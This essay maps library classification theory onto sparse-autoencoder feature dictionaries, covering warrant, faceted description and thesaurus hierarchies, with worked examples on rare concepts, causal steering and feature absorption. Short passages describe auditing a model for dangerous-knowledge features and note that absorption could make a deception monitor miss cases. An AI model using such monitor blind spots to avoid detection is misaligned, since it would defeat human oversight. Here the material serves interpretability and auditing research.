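Literary warrant always depends on a particular collection. The Library of Congress exists mainly to serve Congress, so its coverage of law, politics and military science is excellent, but it does not collect systematically in every field. Barité lists medicine and agriculture among the weaker ones. A scheme built from such a collection has the same strengths and gaps. Hjørland concludes more generally that a scheme based on one literature is poorly suited to classifying another.

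A feature dictionary depends on two collections of text, one used to train the model and one used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues used very similar mixtures for both, so they could not tell whether a concept got a feature because of its frequency in the model's text or in the SAE's. If frequency in the SAE's text matters, researchers can get features for rare concepts by training a new SAE on passages that mention them more often. But if a concept was too rare in the model's text for the model to learn a representation of it, no choice of text for the SAE will produce a feature for it.

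Later research suggests that the SAE's own training does make a difference. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) improved access to rare concepts by choosing specialized training text and by using an objective called tilted risk, which gives more weight to the inputs with the highest loss than a plain average would. Choosing specialized text is like building a medical classification from a medical library instead of a general one. If the concept that occurs once in a billion tokens became a hundred times more common, its frequency would be one in ten million. With 11.7 million live features, that is about the frequency at which the SAE becomes more likely than not to have a feature for the concept, assuming that frequency in the SAE's training text is what matters and that the number of live features stays the same.

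It also helps to know roughly how rare the wanted concepts are. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation, a method set up in advance for features that fire at a range of frequencies. In a test on artificial data with 128 known features, the method recovered all of them when the chosen range was complete and five (3.9%) when it was wrong. Artificial data are much tidier than a language model's activations, so these figures show how sensitive the method is to the chosen range, but not how well it would work on a real model.

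### What a missing feature tells an auditor

An auditor who checks a model for dangerous knowledge might search its feature dictionary for the relevant concepts. This works for dangerous subjects that people often write about. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found features related to biological weapons, deception and backdoors in code. But how often a concept appears has little to do with how much harm it can do, and the search could miss a particular method of making a nerve agent that appears only a handful of times in the training text.

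A model can have a concept even if researchers find no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. A model can also represent a concept through a combination of broader features. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a search may fail because of the SAE's constraints, training text or encoder, or because of where in the model the researchers looked.

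A missing feature is still some evidence that the model lacks the concept, but the evidence is weaker for rarer concepts. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows a concept, and assumes that a model without the concept would never have a feature for it. If 60% of known concepts of that kind have features, as with the boroughs, then finding none lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. If the concept is so rare that only 2% of known concepts like it have features, the probability falls only to 49.5%. The 50% prior and the 2% figure are invented, but the result would be much the same for any rare concept. An auditor who reports "no feature found" should therefore also report how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text and how many live features the dictionary has.

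### Starting from the auditor's list

Auditors could instead start by listing the concepts they need, give each one a class, and only then look for matching features. This is user warrant, but the American standard's version doesn't quite fit because it depends on frequent requests, and perhaps only one auditor will ever ask about a given toxin. The standard's third category, organizational warrant, is closer. It justifies a term by the needs and priorities of the organization that will use the vocabulary, so a single request can be enough if the stakes are high.

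If the search finds no feature for a concept, its class can stay on the list with a note pointing to the nearest broader feature, much as Dewey gives small topics standing room. The auditor can then look for the concept without the dictionary, for example by training a probe on passages that do and don't involve it. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect the concept directly from the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that anyone who uses SAE features to detect a known target should compare them with such a probe.

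The objection is that the auditor's expectations then determine what the audit can find. People list the dangers they have already imagined and choose test passages to match. If a model distinguishes between two situations in a way nobody thought of, nobody will ask about it. F. W. Lancaster, an early advocate of user warrant, held that whoever makes a vocabulary must know a good deal about its users and their likely requests. That is reasonable for a library, whose readers can come back and ask again, but an auditor who doesn't know what to ask has nobody to correct the list. Finding the unexpected was also one of the attractions of an unsupervised method like an SAE.

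This objection is sound, but it supports using both sources rather than giving up the list. An auditor can find things in the features from training that were not on the list, and the list covers concepts too rare to get features. Barité quotes the researcher Julia Bullard's observation that library designers also combine the various warrants every day, even though the warrants contradict one another in theory.

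Mixing kinds of warrant is safer if each class has a record of why it was created. Kwaśnik suggests that a classification should show both the change from "firemen" to "firefighters" and the warrant for it. The authority record for a concept could likewise say whether the class was created because someone noticed a feature or because an auditor requested it. Without that entry, a later reader might take a long list of classes about weapons as a finding about the model, when it only reflects the auditors' concerns.

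### Causal effect as a warrant

The effect of a feature on the model's output might also justify a class. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on computer functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. They held this feature at five times its maximum value and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model's output was 3 instead of 2, with an explanation that the function returned the sum of its inputs. This effect is a fairly strong reason to have a class for addition functions, and it doesn't depend on how often such functions occur or whether anyone has asked for them.

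None of the 21 warrants in Barité's table justifies a class by its effect on the thing it classifies. They are based on documents, specialists, communities, institutions, markets or users. The nearest library equivalent is the circular effect that Martínez-Ávila and Budd describe, in which a missing class discourages research. But that effect works through people and changes the books they write later, whereas a feature acts directly on the text the model is producing.

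Judging features by their causal effect would also correct for an omission in SAE training, whose loss has no term for what a feature does to the output. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average loss, even if it completely changes the model's answer when it fires.

The evidence is harder to interpret than the addition example suggests. The model never reaches five times the maximum on its own in the sampled text, so the experiment shows what the feature can do, which may differ from what it normally does. An edit can also work through a route the model was not using before, as in the patching experiment described earlier. The opposite error is also possible. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that switching off a feature the model uses may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

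Another source of error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. In the bridge example, an activation of (3, 4) with the feature at 4.95 gives a reconstruction of (2.97, 3.96), which leaves an error of (0.03, 0.04). Switching the feature off and passing on the new reconstruction gives (0, 0), so the edit has removed both the feature and the error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original activation and changing only the feature's contribution:

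$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ holds the decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit. In the example this leaves (0.03, 0.04), as it should. The difference is tiny here, but the Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and discarding that much could by itself change the output.

With controls of this kind, causal effect does seem to be a warrant of its own, but only for the narrow claim that the model can use a distinction. It would be a poor requirement for classes in general. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that responds to lies in other people's writing may not affect whether the model itself is honest, but someone who monitors conversations for fraud would still want a class for it.

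## Facets: describing a feature along several independent lines

One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the". One fires on "the" in physics text, and another on "the" in mathematics. Each combination is common enough to have its own feature, so under literary warrant each could also have its own class. But "a", "of" and the full stop have similar families, and a scheme with a class for every word in every kind of text would be almost as long as the dictionary. Librarians had the same trouble with compound subjects, and some stopped listing compounds.

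### Listing compounds or building them

An enumerative scheme lists every subject it allows, including compounds such as "wooden boats in Norway". A faceted scheme lists only simple terms, sorted into groups such as materials and places, and the cataloguer combines them as each book requires. Each group, called a facet, comes from dividing things by a single characteristic. Hjørland's *Facet analysis* traces Ranganathan's inspiration to Meccano, a construction toy he came across in a London shop in 1924. Dewey's scheme also combines terms to a small extent. In 598.0944, the number for birds in France, the digits for France can also follow the numbers for many other subjects.

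If a scheme has $k$ facets with $n_1, \dots, n_k$ values, the number of terms it needs and the number of compounds it can express are

$$n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k \quad \text{and} \quad n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

Five facets of ten values each need 50 terms and can express 100,000 compounds. If cataloguers may leave some facets blank, the total rises to 161,050. Most of these compounds will never come up, but nobody has to decide in advance which ones will. However, each book now needs up to five terms instead of one.

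SAE training favours the opposite trade-off, since it penalizes active features but not extra dictionary entries. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, representing a shape takes two of the six separate features but only one of the nine combined features. A wide dictionary therefore tends towards enumeration, and a faceted catalogue of its features would need fewer terms.

Bricken and colleagues think at least some combined features, such as one for "the" in mathematics, probably belong to the model itself, though they considered the possibility that the model keeps the two separate and the SAE's penalty creates the combinations. Their reason is that combined features allow sharper predictions. In a one-layer model, features add to the score of each possible next token. Suppose a "the" feature adds 1 to the score of "denominator" and a mathematics feature adds 2, for a total of 3. If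 the best score after "the" in mathematics is 5, a combined feature can add the missing 2 there, whereas increasing what either separate feature adds would also raise the score in places where it should stay low, such as after "the" in a recipe.

A cataloguer can describe a feature by facets whether the model stores it whole or as separate parts. For example, a feature can be coded as "the" plus mathematics even if the model stores it whole, just as a single book on wooden boats in Norway can be catalogued by material, object and place.

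### Which categories, and in what order

Ranganathan thought five categories were enough for any subject: personality, matter, energy, space and time. Personality is the thing in question, and energy covers actions and processes. A book on painting wooden boats in Norway in the 1890s would have the values boats, wood, painting, Norway and the 1890s.

The Classification Research Group, a British circle that developed his ideas, proposed faceted classification as the basis of all information retrieval in a 1955 manifesto (Raghavan, 2024, *Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory*). The group's list has thirteen categories: thing, kind, part, property, material, process, operation, patient (whatever undergoes an action), product, by-product, agent, space and time. Many of these are roles, so the same thing can change category from one discipline to another. The group's example, repeated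 in Hudon's *Facet*, is straw, which is an entity in botany, a material in construction and a product in agriculture.

Some fields need facets of their own. *How to Make a Faceted Classification and Put It On the Web* (Denton, 2003) lists eighteen facets that B. C. Vickery, a member of the group, used for soil alone, including texture, climate, the organisms in the soil and the equipment for working it.

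A shelf or a written code also needs a citation order, a rule for which facet comes first. If boats come before places, books on boats stand together, but books on Norway are scattered. Ranganathan ordered his five categories from the most concrete to the least. In the first Cranfield experiments, an early comparison of retrieval systems, the faceted system did worse than its rivals. Its success rate rose to 83% in a supplementary test that filed each topic under several entries. These results, which Hjørland takes from Vickery, suggest that filing each topic under only one entry caused much of the poor performance.

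Denton drops the requirement of a fixed facet order because users can start from any facet on a web page. A search page for features could drop it too, but anyone who exports its entries as a single list still has to choose an order.

### Spiteri's tests for a facet

Ranganathan's rules are notoriously hard to follow. In 1998 the Canadian researcher Louise Spiteri condensed them and the British group's rules into a simplified model for students. Denton quotes the model's principles, seven of which concern the choice of facets. The right-hand column applies each of these seven to feature dictionaries, with invented examples of facets that would fail it.

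| Principle | Requirement | A facet for features that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | The facet clearly separates the things it divides | "Model", in a catalogue that covers only one model |
| Relevance | It suits the purpose and scope of the scheme | The day of the week on which training ended |
| Ascertainability | People can establish its values | "Whether the model truly understands the concept" |
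| Permanence | It records lasting qualities | The current label, which a new labelling model may change |
| Homogeneity | Its values are all of one sort | A list containing medicine, law and layer 12 |
| Mutual exclusivity | It represents one characteristic and doesn't overlap with other facets | "Topic" alongside "field of study", with chemistry in both |
| Fundamental categories | Its categories come from the subject, since none suit every subject | Ranganathan's five, adopted without checking whether they fit |

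Denton, following Kwaśnik, recommends a plain grid when a classification has only two independent aspects, and facets when it has three or more. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features like those for "the" might form a two-dimensional family, with the word on one axis and the context on the other. A grid would be enough for that family, but it could not also show what a feature does to the output or where in the model it sits.

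### A trial set of facets

A first set of facets for language-model features might look like this:

1. Trigger: the token or idea on which the feature fires.
2. Subject context: the kind of text in which it has to appear.
3. Linguistic form: the sort of unit involved, such as a character, part of a word, a whole word or a phrase.
4. Effect on output: the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.
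5. Layer and component: the feature's place in the model.

Bricken and colleagues observed three patterns that support separating trigger from context. Some features fire throughout one kind of text, such as DNA sequences. Others, mostly in small dictionaries, fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Still others, very common in larger dictionaries, fire on a token in a particular context. Two facets can describe all three, because a cataloguer can leave the trigger blank for the DNA feature and the context blank for the "P" feature.

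A facet for linguistic form lets someone gather, for example, all the features that fire on digits, whatever the text is about. Layer and component do best on Spiteri's tests for ascertainability and permanence, since their values are known before anyone looks at an example, but they don't describe what a feature means. Hudon reports that the philosopher Martin Frické calls simple attributes of this kind "ersatz" facets, because they don't connect a thing with other things as real facets do. Library catalogues offer similar filters for language and date of publication, and readers still find them useful.

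Effect on output has the best experimental support, from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither fact alone would make a good label, but together they identify a feature for war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

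Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested separately how well a description captures what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input-based test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activity is higher on the first five. In the output-based test, the researchers turn up the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model receives all three sets of text and picks the one that best matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

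They also compared ways of describing a feature. The usual way relies on the passages where the feature fires most strongly. One alternative multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Another turns up the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

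For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, descriptions based on the strongest passages passed the output-based test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the matrix. On the input-based test, the strongest passages usually gave the better description. Combining the methods improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the input and output descriptions of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects of the feature and were more informative together. For another 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. A label based only on inputs would therefore have left something out for up to 59 of these features,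 though the proportion may differ for features that fail one of the tests.

Separate facets also help with "dead" features, which have no known trigger, because a cataloguer can record the effect of many of them before anyone finds a trigger. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for dead features from descriptions of their outputs. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, but only 9.1% of those in its MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. Most successes needed only a marker that opens the text and one other token.

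The matrix method works less well for establishing a feature's effect in early layers, because their output passes through many more steps before it becomes text. The method can also describe only what individual tokens can express, so it is poorly suited to a feature that tracks position in a passage.

### Four features coded

The table applies the five facets to features that Bricken and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each cell summarizes the published descriptions in a cataloguer's words, and the values for context and form are partly a matter of judgement.

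| Facet | Feature 341 (dictionary of 512) | Feature 15,021 (dictionary of 16,384) | Feature 2,364 (dictionary of 4,096) | Feature 5,635 (Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "the", and sometimes "this" or "special" | "the" | Digits | Political events and milestones |
| Subject context | Mathematics | Machine learning | Base64 data | Politics |
| Linguistic form | Word before a noun | Word before a noun | Single character | No fixed form |
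| Effect on output | Raises "denominator", "remainder", "theorem" | Raises "dataset", "classifier" | Raises base64 tokens, but digits much less | Raises words for days, weeks and months |
| Layer and component | Only layer, MLP | Only layer, MLP | Only layer, MLP | Layer 19, MLP |

The two features for "the" have the same main trigger, form and location, but differ in context and effect. A search under "the" would find both, while a search under mathematics would find only the first. The effect also explains why feature 341 sometimes fires on "special". Bricken and colleagues interpret feature 341 as predicting noun phrases in mathematical text, and "special" comes before nouns just as "the" does.

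A label such as "digits in base64" would miss that feature 2,364 also makes the model less likely to predict another digit. A single digit is rarely followed by another because the program that divides text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The effect facet should therefore record what a feature suppresses as well as what it promotes, a distinction Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not draw in their descriptions.

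Feature 5,635 shows a weakness in the trial set. Its trigger and context are nearly the same, which breaks Spiteri's rule against overlap. The two are easy to tell apart when the trigger is a token, but much harder when it is an idea. One remedy would be to fill in the context only when it narrows the trigger, which would leave it blank here. Recording the effect is still useful, because someone looking for features that promote words about time would not otherwise think to look under politics.

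### Breaking features into simpler ones

Assigning values by hand would take far too long for a dictionary of a million features. Leask and colleagues found a way to break features into simpler parts automatically. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 components, of which about four were active for each feature.

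Many of the results look like descriptions from a faceted scheme. The feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The feature for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, actions, Ireland, and words that start with R. The feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, presumably because Google is based in one.

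To test whether a feature's components identify it, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the components and asked it to choose the right feature from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong answers were random features. Distinguishing a feature for Einstein from, say, one for web addresses is much easier than distinguishing it from one for Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist.

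The components also accounted for only 55.47% of the variance in the feature directions. With 2,304 components there are over a trillion possible sets of four, so a shortage of combinations can't explain the remainder. Some of it may be training noise, and some may be specific to the individual feature. A library scheme similarly leaves part of a subject undescribed when two books on different subjects get the same combination of terms.

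A meta-SAE produces terms but doesn't sort them into facets. Someone still has to assign "words that start with a capital E" to form and "electricity" to subject. "German" has no obvious place in the trial set, which suggests adding a facet for place or nationality, at least for features about people. The terms can therefore be used to test a set of facets as well as to supply its values.

The components may also already exist in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues found that they closely resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each component with its nearest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. A small dictionary might therefore serve as the list of simple terms for a large one, and its labels would need checking only once.

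### When one facet predicts another

Frické holds that facets must be independent, meaning that the value chosen in one doesn't restrict which values can be combined with it from another. A weaker kind of dependence is common and mostly harmless. Books on penguins are often about Antarctica, but a library still benefits from separate facets for animals and places because some books may be about penguins in zoos elsewhere.

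Mutual information measures how much one facet reveals about another. If $p(a, b)$ is the share of features with value $a$ in one facet and $b$ in the other, then

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In an invented catalogue of 100 features, each feature has one of two triggers ("the" or digits) and one of two contexts (mathematics or computer code). If each combination has 25 features, the mutual information between trigger and context is zero. If all 50 "the" features belong to mathematics and all 50 digit features to code, it is 1 bit, and the second facet adds nothing to the first. If 40 "the" features belong to mathematics and 40 digit features to code, with 10 features in each of the other two combinations, it is about 0.28 bits, and both facets are worth keeping.

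Linguistic form would do badly by this measure wherever the trigger is a specific word, since the form of "the" never changes. A program could fill in that facet from the trigger, so the facet would help with searching but would not be a separate line of description. The DNA feature is an extreme case, because its trigger, context, form and effect all record much the same fact. It fires on strings of the letters A, C, G and T, in text about DNA, and makes tokens such as "AGT" more likely.

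Hjørland's deeper objection to building blocks is that their meaning may change depending on what they are combined with. Bricken and colleagues mention a word that fits this objection, "die", which is a definite article in German but refers to death or dice in English. A trigger facet that records only spelling would put the German and English words under one value. That is acceptable if the facet is meant to record tokens, but anyone who used it to count features about death would get the wrong number.

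### The days of the week

Facets also presuppose that a description can be divided into separate lines, which is not true of some structures in a model. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns each relevant input a point in a space of one or more dimensions, which is broader than the definition built into an SAE. They call such a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

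The days of the week come close to this. Engels and colleagues found them arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Suppose Monday sits at (1, 0) on a circle of radius one, and the other days follow at equal intervals. Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Only these two days have a horizontal position of 0.62, so the coordinates are far from independent. If all seven days are equally common, the horizontal coordinate supplies 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to fix the vertical one. No rotation of the axes gives a figure lower than 1.95.

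To find such structures, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. This works because the sparsity penalty discourages covering a plane with only two features, which would both have to fire on almost every point. Training instead tends to produce many features that point in different directions within the plane. A dictionary lists them separately, with nothing to show that they belong together.

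Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for arithmetic on days and months, where counting past the end leads back to the start. They supported this by intervening on the circle. A catalogue that described only the individual features would omit their arrangement, which the models need for the calculation.

Engels and colleagues also report that the circle in Mistral reflects a continuous notion of time, so points between two days are meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring and considers another explanation for the points between days, that the surrounding text shifts them there. To separate the two explanations, the paper takes 49,678 passages that end in a weekday and replaces the last word with each of the seven days in turn. The seven activations from each passage share the same context, so any differences among them come from the day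 alone.

The outcome would decide whether a catalogue gives "day" seven values or a continuous scale. Either way, "day" should be one facet, with an entry for the whole group and a note of the order. Spiteri suggests chronological order as one way to arrange the values within a facet, which normally means a line with a beginning and an end. A catalogue of features would also need to allow for a ring, in which Sunday is next to Monday.

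### Choosing the categories before studying the field

Hjørland's main criticism of facet analysis is that it is rationalist. He argues that its practitioners start with general categories and divide a field by logic, when they should start with what specialists have discovered about it. In his example, the formula H₂O looks like a perfect faceted description of water, a compound built from simple terms, but chemists had to discover hydrogen and oxygen and could not have found them by analysing the word "water". People who had earlier divided the world into earth, air, fire and water were combining the wrong elements.

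Defenders reply that facet analysis starts from the literature. *Ranganathan and the Net* describes it as an a posteriori approach that takes its terms from the field. Vickery wrote in 1959 that the grouping of terms in a new field "cannot be carried out a priori" and must begin with a concrete examination of its literature. Spiteri's rule that no categories are fundamental to every subject also supports this view. Denton's procedure begins with collecting a representative sample of the things to classify.

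Hjørland quotes Vickery's passage but objects that Vickery doesn't explain how to get from the literature to the categories. Jack Mills, another member of the British group, claimed that a colleague who worked upwards from individual terms ended up with remarkably similar schemes, but Hjørland could find no evidence for this.

The method allows for evidence, as its defenders say, but Hjørland is right that this doesn't guarantee good categories. His water example applies especially to neural networks. A text about chemistry at least has an author who can say what the terms mean, but nobody knows the elements of a language model in advance, and categories such as "subject" and "linguistic form" come from the way people describe language. The trial set has this fault because it is based on a handful of published features, three of the four coded examples come from a single-layer model, and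 the researchers who published the features had already chosen ones that people could understand.

Researchers could check whether the five facets are enough with a fairly small study. They could draw a few hundred features at random from several layers of a larger model, code half of them with the five facets, and have people who have never seen the facets group the other half by whatever differences they notice. They could also compare the results with a meta-SAE's components, which come from the geometry of the dictionary. Two of the three decompositions described above included spelling (the capital E of Einstein and the R of rugby), which few librarians would have thought to use in classifying either subject. If the study kept finding differences like this that the five facets don't cover, the scheme would need new facets. Features that fit nowhere should stay in a separate list until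 there are enough of them to show what is missing.

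## Broader and narrower: when a hierarchy of features is a real one

The values within a facet often need to be arranged in a hierarchy. In the subject context facet, for example, algebra belongs below mathematics, because someone who searches a feature dictionary for mathematics will probably want the algebra features too. Librarians have strict rules about when a thesaurus may list one term as broader than another, and many of the hierarchies researchers have built from SAE features break those rules.

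### Kinds, parts and instances

Under ISO 25964, the international standard for thesauri (ISO, 2011), one concept is narrower than another only if its scope falls completely within the other's. Both must also belong to the same basic category, such as things, actions or materials. Gold can be narrower than metals because both are materials, but casting can't, because it is an action performed on metals.

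The most common hierarchical relation is between a kind and a larger class, such as parrots and birds. It must pass an "all and some" test. All parrots are birds by definition, and some birds are parrots. Parrots and pets fail the test because only some parrots are pets, so an indexer with a book about parrots as pets should assign both terms.

A part can be narrower than a whole, but normally only if it belongs only to that whole. This mostly limits the relation to organs of the body, places, fields of study and social structures such as armies. Toronto is narrower than Ontario, but wheels are not narrower than bicycles, since cars and wheelbarrows also have wheels. The last permitted relation is between a class and a named individual, such as capital cities and Paris.

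A thesaurus can still connect terms that fail these tests, but it marks them as related rather than as broader and narrower. *Semantic Relationships used in Controlled Vocabularies*, a tutorial on the American standard, gives cars and carburettors as an example, because other machines also have carburettors. In the Library of Congress Subject Headings, the entry for *Birds* lists ornithology as a related term, because ornithology is a field of study and a bird is an animal.

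A term can have several parents if each link passes the tests. For example, a piano is both a keyboard instrument and a stringed instrument, so a thesaurus should list it under both.

These rules matter most when someone searches. A reader who looks up "birds" can ask the system to include every narrower term, a feature ISO calls search explosion. If wheels were listed under bicycles, an exploded search for bicycles would also return material about the wheels of cars and wheelbarrows.

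### Groups made from similarity or co-occurrence

Researchers usually build hierarchies of features from measurements. The map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler, which relies on similarity between labels, has broad regions that a user can open to see finer ones. One region, which they named "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", contains a feature for decorative bullets and arrows, another for colour words in figure captions, and a third that fires on file extensions but also on the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

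The region is useful for browsing, but it is not a broader term for these features, because a colour word in a caption is not a kind of programming, glyph or emoji. A thesaurus may also group terms under a heading that is not itself a term, called a node label in the American standard. But even a node label is supposed to show the principle used to divide the terms below it, and it is hard to say what that principle would be here.

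Co-occurrence looks more promising because it has a direction. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, used it to arrange words from documents that a search had returned. They placed term $x$ above term $y$ if

$$P(x \mid y) \geq 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad P(y \mid x) < 1$$

In words, at least 80% of the documents that contain $y$ also contain $x$, and some documents contain $x$ without $y$. The threshold was originally 100%, but many plausible pairs narrowly failed because a few documents contained $y$ without $x$.

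For a search about electric cars, the method produced a sensible group under "pollution" that included smog. It also linked "average fuel economy standard" with "electric vehicles", which Sanderson and Croft found less convincing. They wanted something looser than a thesaurus. Their opening example puts movies under entertainment, as a kind of entertainment, and actors under movies, as an aspect of movies. A thesaurus would also put movies under entertainment, but it would list actors as a term related to movies.

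Lowering the threshold to 80% also removes the "all" from the all-and-some test. Suppose 85 of 100 documents about parrots also mention pets. The rule would put parrots under pets, although the other 15 documents may be about wild parrots. Raising the threshold would help, but even at 100% the rule could make the same mistake in a collection for pet owners, which might contain no documents about wild parrots. Co-occurrence in a collection can't show that all parrots are pets by definition, which is what the thesaurus rule requires.

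Co-occurrence can also miss valid links. For example, a document about parrots may never use the word "bird". SAEs have a similar problem, and their training objective makes it worse.

### How absorption makes holes in a broad feature

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one has taken over its role. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6,510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1,085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead.

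A small calculation shows why training produces this result. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for starting with S and one for being the word "short". The word "sand" gives (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1) because it also starts with S.

1. In the dictionary a person would choose, one feature has the direction (1, 0) and means "starts with S", and the other has the direction (0, 1) and means "short".
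2. To rebuild (1, 1), both features must fire at 1. With the penalty $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2.
3. Now turn the "short" feature to the direction (0.71, 0.71), so that it also carries the information about S. This feature alone can rebuild (1, 1) by firing at 1.41, and the loss falls to 0.141.
4. The "starts with S" feature must now stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would be wrong. Encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this, since they give 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

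Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, but the one with the hole has the lower loss. This works only because "short" never occurs without S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one could fire only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one, and the other two were unaffected.

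In Gemma itself, the researchers tested whether feature 1,085 carries the information about S. They trained a probe to detect words that start with S and compared its direction with the features' directions. Feature 1,085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6,510. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6,510 normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's tendency to name the right letter far more than switching off any other feature did. Once they had removed the S component from feature 1,085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

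They measured how common this is with an absorption rate:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens on which absorption occurs}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly as having the letter}}$$

A token counts as a case of absorption only if all the main features for its letter are inactive and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect than the rest. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, since the measure misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share its role.

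As concepts, "the word 'short'" and "words that start with S" pass the all-and-some test. Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy of features in much the same way, by requiring the broader feature to fire whenever the narrower one does. Feature 6,510, the broader feature here, breaks this rule because it doesn't fire on "short". A program that looked for hierarchy in the features' activity would find little or no link between it and the feature for "short", and a label such as "starts with S" wouldn't show that the word is missing. Such omissions matter more when the broad feature is meant to detect something like deception, because a monitor that relied on it could miss whole classes of cases.

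Library indexes have similar-looking gaps. An indexer who assigns "parrots" to a book need not also assign "birds", because an exploded search for birds will include parrots. If a catalogue of features recorded that "short" comes under "starts with S", an exploded search could fill the gap in the same way. But an SAE doesn't record the link, and it omits the broad feature for some words and not others, so a user can't tell which narrower features to add.

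### Building the hierarchy into training

Absorption pays because the SAE only has to rebuild the activation with its full dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, removed much of this advantage by training several dictionaries at once, each inside the next, like Russian dolls. One of their SAEs has 65,536 features. Its first 2,048 must rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on through five sizes. Leaving out a small additional term, the loss is the sum of the errors:

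$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $M$ is the list of sizes.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature. If that feature stays off for "short", the dictionary produces (0, 0) and has an error of 2. If it fires, the dictionary produces (1, 0) and the error is 1. With the same penalty as before at both sizes, the total loss is 2.14 with the hole and 1.30 without it, so training now favours keeping the broad feature intact.

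The effect on real models was large. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of a similar type, both with an average of 40 active features per token. In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had features of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also had features for the two names, but its general feature still fired on both.

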